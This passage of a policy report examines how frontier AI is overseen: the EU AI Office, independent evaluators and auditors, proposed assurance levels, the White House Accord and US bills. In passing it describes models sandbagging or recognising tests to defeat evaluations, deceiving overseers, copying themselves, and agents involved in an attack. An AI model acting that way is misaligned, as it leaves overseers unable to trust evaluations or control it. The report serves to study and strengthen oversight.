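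Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office's legal powers are sufficient and that the Commission should give it the resources and political backing to use them at once. He is probably right that understaffing is a bigger problem than a lack of powers, at least for models on the market. Understaffing is also easier to fix than a gap in the law.

### Relying on developers' own tests

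Even with more staff, the office would still depend on developers. According to the open letter in Uuk's November newsletter, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing use and evaluation results.

The Act addresses this on paper. The Code requires outside evaluators in many cases, a developer that supplies misleading information risks a fine, and the Commission can demand access to a model and run its own tests. The threat of an evaluation may improve developers' reports even if the office carries out only a few. But the threat works only if developers believe the office could find a mistake, so the office has good reason to conduct at least one full evaluation soon.

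The AI Office is also looking at embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. METR did similar work at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. Its questions include what a developer may redact and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. If the office normally expected developers to give such access, evaluators would depend less on a developer's goodwill than METR did.

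### How well the rules fit agents

The Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to include most agents. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the law makes three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that regulators can draw a clear boundary around a system when someone deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a well-defined role.

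The first assumption causes problems for the rules on particular uses. Most of the duties in these rules apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on its intended use. A general-purpose agent that both books travel and screens job applicants has no single intended use. The model rules work better for such agents because they place duties on the developer that apply however the model is used.

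Timing is a bigger problem for the model rules. A developer's report describes the model at release, but an agent's behaviour can change with its tools, its instructions and the other agents it interacts with. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in time. The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion, because OpenAI's agents were active for weeks before a security alert went off.

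The Code's signatories also promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. The office asks about monitoring after release, so it isn't relying on the first report alone. No regulator could watch every agent in real time, and developers are better placed to do so. The office could reasonably limit itself to checking that developers' monitoring works.

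The AI Office will also need corrective measures that suit agents. Withdrawing a model may achieve little if the developer can replace it with one that behaves the same way. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised this problem with Soares and suggested that regulators specify other measures they might require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. Such a measure could also apply to the developer's next model.

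## Independent evaluators and auditors

The European AI Office can hire outside experts to test a model, and the Code of Practice often requires developers to do the same. In the United States, six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A small group of private organisations would do most of this work.

Independent evaluators test models, for example by finding out whether a model can complete a simulated cyberattack, while auditors check the companies that develop them. An auditor might ask whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether it tested the version now on sale, and whether managers followed their own rules when they approved the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant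 standards, with deep access to non-public information. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could benefit from more demand for audits.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and found that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. More recently it has studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain this. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office.

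Apollo Research, which created the best-known tests for scheming, focuses on deception. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at 15–20, compared with 21–50 at METR.

METR once stated, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. But Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits of a frontier developer. METR's longer assessment of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 was even closer to an audit, because it examined a claim the company had made about itself.

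### How an engagement works

Before an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator negotiate a contract, which usually covers the scope of the work, the evaluator's access and the right to publish. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. METR, the research organisation RAND and six other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the Forum has issued a minimum standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and choose their own methods, and their payment can't depend on the result.

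Most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. A few see a model before release, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Brundage and colleagues also describe practical obstacles, such as low query limits and developers who update the model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Companies often won't rule out training on the evaluator's questions, which can make later evaluations unreliable. Evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks to do their work and sometimes have only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months.

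An evaluator with deeper access has to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR restricts even among its own staff. These restrictions should reassure developers, but they also mean few people can check the most sensitive parts of METR's reasoning.

Developers usually report outside tests in a system card, often with little detail about the methods. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessors without naming them. Some evaluators also publish their own accounts, if their contracts allow it.

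Philanthropists and developers pay for most of this work. METR is unusually strict about taking money from developers. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, and METR refuses donations from the developers' employees. It does accept free access to models and free use of them. This seems a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but METR couldn't do its current work if developers stopped providing this access.

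### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
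|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals; logs, computing records and safety cases; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
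| 3 (high) | Several years | Full internals of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the supply of chips |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

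By a very uncertain estimate, a level 1 audit might cost $300,000–$600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing power.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

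- The auditor examines a well-behaved flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when software chains many harmless-looking steps into an attack.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

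The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first error, because even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the research prototype behind the attack.

### Why current practice is at level 1

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in current practice. Outside evaluators mostly tested single models for short periods, relied on what developers told them, and didn't return when the model changed. They seldom examined how a company makes decisions, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

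METR's autumn work at Anthropic suggests that practice has since moved towards level 2. However, that work addressed a single question, while a level 2 audit would look at company practices more broadly.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 is especially important for deception and evaluation awareness, two of the four cross-sector capabilities. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness can defeat the standard tests on which a level 1 auditor relies. The paper's methods for level 2 include using the model's internals to investigate sandbagging. Level 1, the recommended minimum for the industry, would therefore give little assurance about these two capabilities, though it could reveal a good deal about cyber-offence.

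### What stands in the way of levels 3 and 4

The paper describes level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible when it was written. It says level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but describes both dates as uncertain.

At these levels, auditors have to show that the company hasn't left out anything important, which is the hardest problem. Even a small omission can matter a lot. For example, an employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

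Auditors could look for hidden models by accounting for a developer's computing power, but even records that look almost complete could leave room for a secret frontier model. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and auditors can explain 97% of their use over a year. The remaining 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all year. Those chips could perform 3,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

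A second problem is that companies often most need to protect the evidence auditors most want. Cryptography may help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but the method is still too slow to use at scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that keeps both the model and the evaluator's questions secret, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

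The third problem is keeping an audit up to date. An auditor's conclusion can become wrong within days if the developer changes a filter or the instructions it gives the model. Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse or drop to a lower level when the conditions behind them change. This would require automatic monitoring, and nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should affect a certificate.

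Some solutions are less technical. Companies could host auditors permanently, as American nuclear plants host inspectors, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. These measures seem more likely than the cryptography to be ready by 2027, but they would require companies' cooperation or a law.

### The case for private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and to adapt as quickly as the industry. They also argue that private auditing prevents any one institution from gaining too much power over AI.

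The paper's own figures weaken the hiring argument, because UK AISI has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees between them. The argument applies better to CAISI, which is much smaller. A government willing to spend the money can apparently build a strong team, although few have done so.

The argument about power is more convincing after the events of 2026, when American officials restricted CAISI's publications and cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A private auditor that doesn't rely on government contracts could contradict officials more easily. However, it couldn't use classified knowledge about attackers unless the government shared it. Private auditing is therefore better suited to testing for deception than to the most sensitive cyber tests.

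### Licensed verification organisations

Some reformers would give private bodies a more formal role. Under their proposals, the government would set an acceptable level of risk and license independent verification organisations to work out how developers should stay within it. Developers would choose a licensed organisation, which would test their models and check their practices. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that did this work badly.

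California's SB 813 is one proposal of this kind. Some reformers would also shield developers from certain lawsuits if they submitted to audits.

The main attraction of licensing is flexibility. Legislators wouldn't need to write a test for evaluation awareness into a statute, and verifiers could replace an outdated benchmark in weeks. Competing verifiers might also find cheaper and better methods.

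But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, especially if every certificate offered the same legal protection. To catch an overly lenient verifier before a disaster, the government would need much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary. It's also unclear how a government would express an acceptable level of risk from deception, since evaluators can't yet convert their results into a probability of harm.

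Brundage and colleagues take no position on whether to give audited developers legal protection, but they warn against offering broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified firms. They think the case for protection is strongest where users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly prevent. That case would exclude most harm from a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself.

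### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
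2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord explicitly covers cyber-offence. Its language on alignment and unintended access could also cover deception and replication, if companies interpret it that way. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

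On 3 December, the six companies agreed with officials to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

| Date | Commitment | What the announcement left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
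| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and whether it may publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for introducing internal controls | How specific the plan must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the company has not complied |

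Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to help make the standards testable, but if it helps write them, it will later be checking its own work.

The accord still goes further than California's law, which doesn't require an audit. It also commits Meta and SpaceX. xAI, SpaceX's predecessor in AI, had worked less consistently with outside assessors than OpenAI or Anthropic. The accord's value will depend on the contracts the companies sign this month, because a company could meet the deadline with a level 1 audit of one model, or by hiring a firm that mostly reviews paperwork.

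### Auditors paid by the companies they check

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm risked losing both fees if it was strict, and it audited some work it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues note that American accounting reforms reduced the conflict of interest from consulting but left auditors dependent on their clients.

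AI auditors will find it harder than accountants to spread their income across clients. In other industries, a common limit is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked equally for all six signatories of the accord would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to pay. The paper suggests that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

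The simplest safeguards are rules about people and contracts. Lead auditors would own no shares directly in the companies they audit, and other team members would disclose theirs. Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, although a long wait could exclude many of the few people with the right skills. The paper proposes letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

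A better solution is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. Insurers are one candidate, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Developers could also pay a levy into a fund from which a regulator or an independent body hires the auditors. The paper recommends no particular model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but it calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. By then, the six companies will instead have hired auditors themselves.

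A levy seems the most practical option for the four cross-sector capabilities, because insurers price risks from past losses, and there are hardly any from models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves.

### Too few qualified firms

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, many of them for governments. They think the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels by drawing on other sources of talent, but couldn't meet demand if every developer immediately wanted the highest levels.

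Large accounting firms and companies that test computer security could supply staff and experience with confidential work, while specialists such as METR or Apollo Research tested for dangerous abilities. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole result. Federally funded research centres could provide people with security clearances. The paper also suggests training academics and creating an accreditation scheme with separate qualifications in areas such as alignment and cybersecurity.

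Auditors might avoid the riskiest models for fear of being sued, for example by a company whose share price falls after a critical report. A legal safe harbour could protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would have to be narrow, or victims of a harmful model might be unable to hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

Audits could get worse if demand for auditors grows faster than supply. If six large companies need auditors by the same date, some may end up with experienced auditing firms that know little about frontier models. Such a firm could confirm that a company ran its deception tests without noticing that the model had recognised it was being tested.

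### No right to enter and no power to compel

Independent evaluators generally have access only as long as the developer allows it. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not be invited back, so evaluators may soften their conclusions without being asked. METR has been open about this risk, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic is encouraging, but losing access would hurt a less established evaluator more.

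Standard contracts would help by settling the terms of access and publication before anyone knows the results. Brundage and colleagues also borrow a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor draws a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, so a refusal would show up in the report. The rule only works once an audit is under way, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to have one.

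Governments could discourage developers from refusing audits by buying AI services for areas such as health and defence only from audited developers. This would affect most large companies, but not those that don't sell to the state. A legal requirement to accept audits would go further. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* lists government-mandated access among the factors that would determine whether METR expands its work of this kind.

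A right of access wouldn't let an auditor stop a release. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, whose members also have duties to shareholders. If the committee ignores a warning, the auditor can resign or, if its contract allows, publish the warning. A law could require auditors to send serious findings to a regulator. The paper similarly suggests that some regulators should receive the full report.

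### An overseer for the auditors

The most ambitious remedy is a body that oversees the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and write standards, which would need government approval. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a non-profit, it could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

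An overseer can check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the two auditors disagree, the overseer can find out why. This would be especially useful in tests for deception, where competent evaluators may interpret a model's behaviour differently. Repeating every audit would double the demand for scarce experts, so an overseer could probably repeat only a sample.

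Many members of the overseer's board would come from outside both AI development and auditing, to keep the industry from controlling the overseer. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove members, making it harder for any one government to change the standards to suit itself. But the American government might well refuse to share that power over its own companies.

The accounting board's record is a reason for modest expectations of oversight for AI auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who paid too little attention to detail or ticked boxes without looking for deeper problems. Finance also has detailed accounting standards, whereas AI auditors have no agreed criteria for judging a frontier model. An overseer could start by inspecting how AI auditors gather evidence, but it could do little to judge whether their verdicts were right until someone defined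 what counts as a safe result.

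## How institutions have made up for missing expertise, access and authority

Each institution described so far lacks something it needs to take charge of an evaluation. UK AISI has the staff but no right to see a model, METR needs an invitation, and a bank supervisor can give orders but can't run the tests. Since 2024 these bodies have tried to fill the gaps by borrowing from one another, with some success for expertise and less for access. Authority is harder to get this way because it usually has to come from a legislature.

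### Borrowing experts and tests

The British and American institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. They published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the benefits of working together. They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after K3's launch and just before Moonshot was due to release the weights. CAISI's own published cyber tests consist of single tasks, but here the two also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which UK AISI had used before. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

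K3 looked weaker on the single tasks. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. In the simulated network, however, K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended system once it was inside, although there were no active defenders. Someone who saw only the Chrome result might have concluded that K3 couldn't carry out a serious attack.

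Working together did not solve the institutes' access problem. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They published nothing about deception or replication.

Joint work is more thorough when a developer helps. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes what UK AISI calls "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

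### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator around the time it changed its name.

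The network has run three joint testing exercises:

- In November 2024, members compared their results on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.
- In February 2025, they tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders.
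- In July 2025, they published an exercise on AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part.

The exercises were meant to improve methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. Better methods are useful because choices such as the token budget affect scores so much. But the United States, which has most of the leading developers, seems not to have taken part in two of the three exercises. It is missing from the Australian list of participants in the second and from UK AISI's list for the third. CAISI had not left the network, since it hosted a network meeting in December 2025.

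The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators when members met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. Alongside the guidance, the French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The Canadian institute recommended publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details.

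This is sensible advice, but the network took about 20 months to produce it, and members have only now turned to guidance on agents. CEPA warns that developers could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if each government sets its own standards. China, Germany, Brazil and Israel have also set up institutes, but none is on the network's list of members. The network can reduce duplication among its members, but it has no power to obtain a model for them.

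### TRAINS and help for regulators

The American government has a similar arrangement among its own agencies. In November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute experts and facilities, and they develop tests and assess risks together.

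This saves CAISI from having to hire its own nuclear physicists and virologists, which it could hardly afford. But outsiders can't easily judge the results. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the task force had not disclosed its benchmarks. NIST's list of subjects includes weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but not deception or replication.

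TRAINS also did little for CAISI's standing. Executive Order 14409 gave the central role to the NSA, a founding member of TRAINS, and doesn't mention CAISI. An institute that depends on other agencies' expertise may find it hard to argue that it should be in charge.

Sector regulators have had less help. In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. If ten regulators had shared it equally, each would have received £1 million, less than 1% of the typical annual cost of an established safety regulator. The government also gave £2 million to the forum through which the competition, communications, data-protection and financial conduct regulators cooperate. The four regulators used it to pilot an advice service for companies whose questions concerned more than one of them. This probably saved some companies from asking each regulator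 the same question, but the service advised on rules and did not test models.

US federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a draft law that would add a safeguard for AI work. A temporary fellow from outside government and the head of the agency would both have to certify that the fellow won't perform "inherently governmental functions". A borrowed expert could then build and run a test, but an official would have to decide what to do about the result.

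### Getting access by agreement

CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data or models without seeing them. In one version of this approach, the developer loads its model into a protected computer and the evaluator loads the test questions. Both sides approve the program that will run, and only the agreed results leave the machine. This keeps the model's weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the developer, which might otherwise train on them later.

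Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so the agreement costs CAISI little. NIST's news list includes the agreement but no results from it. The method removes a good reason for refusing access, but a developer can still refuse simply because it doesn't want an outsider to test its model.

Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the American government, CAISI will support evaluations for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use AI. Developers want government customers, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate. However, an evaluation at the point of purchase will usually come after public release, and a buyer mainly needs to know whether the product works and keeps data safe.

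Sometimes a developer needs knowledge that only the government has. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted a filter that could tell a physics student's question from an attempt to design a bomb. The NNSA couldn't share weapons secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' private conversations.

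The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter. Anthropic then ran the filter on artificial conversations it had generated and sent the filter's judgements to the NNSA, which compared them with its own. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests and that the company had started using it on Claude.

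A test on artificial conversations is only a first step, because dangerous conversations are rare in real use. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Still, the NNSA and Anthropic each contributed what the other lacked without revealing its secrets. The NSA could probably do something similar for cyberattacks, though not for deception, by giving developers warning signs drawn from classified cases.

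These agreements also depend on good relations. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the White House banned Claude from military use in March 2026 after Anthropic tried to limit how the military used it.

### The bills before Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. Members also voted to have the centre develop standards for agents and assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The trend assessments are relevant to the threshold that Anthropic and METR disagreed about.

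The bill authorises up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress could still provide less. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer gives a procedural explanation, that House rules capped the amount at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on specially hired technical experts.

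CAISI's current funding is about $500,000 per person, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $20 million would pay for about 40 people and let CAISI do its current work a little better. With $100 million, it could pay for about 200 people and would have roughly the resources of UK AISI.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes the larger sum for 2027 to 2029, fees from industry, and the power to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. CAISI would license independent verification organisations. Every developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one to check whether the developer was following its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. These organisations would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would help attract auditors but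 remove one reason for them to be careful.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer reports that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors turned some other parts of the draft into separate bills.

The most important of these is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. It keeps the licensed verifiers but has a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security oversee them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and omits the draft's $100 million and special hiring powers. It adds that Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, has left. The bill would therefore give the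 new regulator considerable powers but no obvious way to hire the experts it needs to use them.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Money | Main new power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, under a new name | $20 million a year | None over developers; it mostly makes CAISI's current role permanent | The House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
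| Draft Great American AI Act | CAISI, in Commerce but outside NIST | $100 million a year, plus fees | Licensing the organisations that audit developers | Its sponsors published only a discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | None of the draft's $100 million | Licensing verifiers and writing rules for safety frameworks | Two House committees received it in July 2026 |

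The FRONTIER Act would fill several gaps in earlier laws. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Its wording on models that deceive their developers is close to California's. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would have given decisions like the one on Fable and Mythos a clearer legal basis.

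The bill would also discourage verifiers from being lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This is a strong incentive, but the penalty applies only after something has gone wrong.

The bill's safety standard is weaker. A developer's precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Both sides of that comparison are highly uncertain, so a verifier could defend almost any conclusion by choosing optimistic numbers. Verifiers would apply the standard only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

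A rival Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the largest models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. House members have considered moving CAISI itself to the Energy, Defense or State Department, Transformer reports, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience handling secrets. For now, the House Science Committee's bill calls only for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST but stay within Commerce.

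The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The paper concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. An underfunded agency could miss every deadline, leaving the law with little effect.

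None of the bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Biotechnology among existing agencies

In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Scientists had learned to move genes between organisms, and no American agency was responsible for the results. The framework treated existing laws as mostly sufficient and assigned products to regulators according to their use, whatever technique had produced them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for foods and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides, and the Agriculture Department for plants that might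 be pests. Where responsibilities overlapped, one agency would lead.

The arrangement avoided years of waiting for a new law, and each agency worked on products it already understood. It let companies bring genetically engineered medicines and crops to market, and it remains in force after revisions in 1992 and 2017. Britain relies on existing regulators for AI for much the same reasons.

The US practice of regulating biotechnology under existing laws worked poorly for products that didn't fit those laws. The Agriculture Department's authority came from laws on plant pests, so in 2011 it found that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant grass whose developer had used no genetic material from a pest. Responsibility for some products also moved between agencies. The FDA cleared a trial of genetically engineered mosquitoes in Florida in 2016, but the EPA took over responsibility for such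 mosquitoes the next year, and the release did not begin until 2021.

StarLink maize is the closest case to the problem of cross-sector capabilities. In 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for people, because one of its proteins might cause allergies. Two years later, testers found the maize in taco shells. The approval depended on farmers and mills keeping the two uses separate. They couldn't, and the EPA later stopped giving approvals of that kind.

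The comparison with biotechnology works well for AI products but poorly for the abilities of the models inside them. Maize had an identifiable trait, which the EPA examined before approving any use. A purely sector-based AI policy would not guarantee that anyone examined a model's abilities before its uses were approved. The biotechnology agencies also had laboratories and scientists for their products from the start, while most sector regulators have nobody who can test a frontier model.

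### A council for risks that nobody owned

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators supervised banks, markets and insurers separately, and none was responsible for risks to the whole system. A subsidiary of the insurer AIG had sold contracts guaranteeing huge amounts of mortgage debt. AIG's main federal supervisor was an agency for savings banks. When the guarantees went bad, the government had to rescue the company, beginning with an $85 billion loan.

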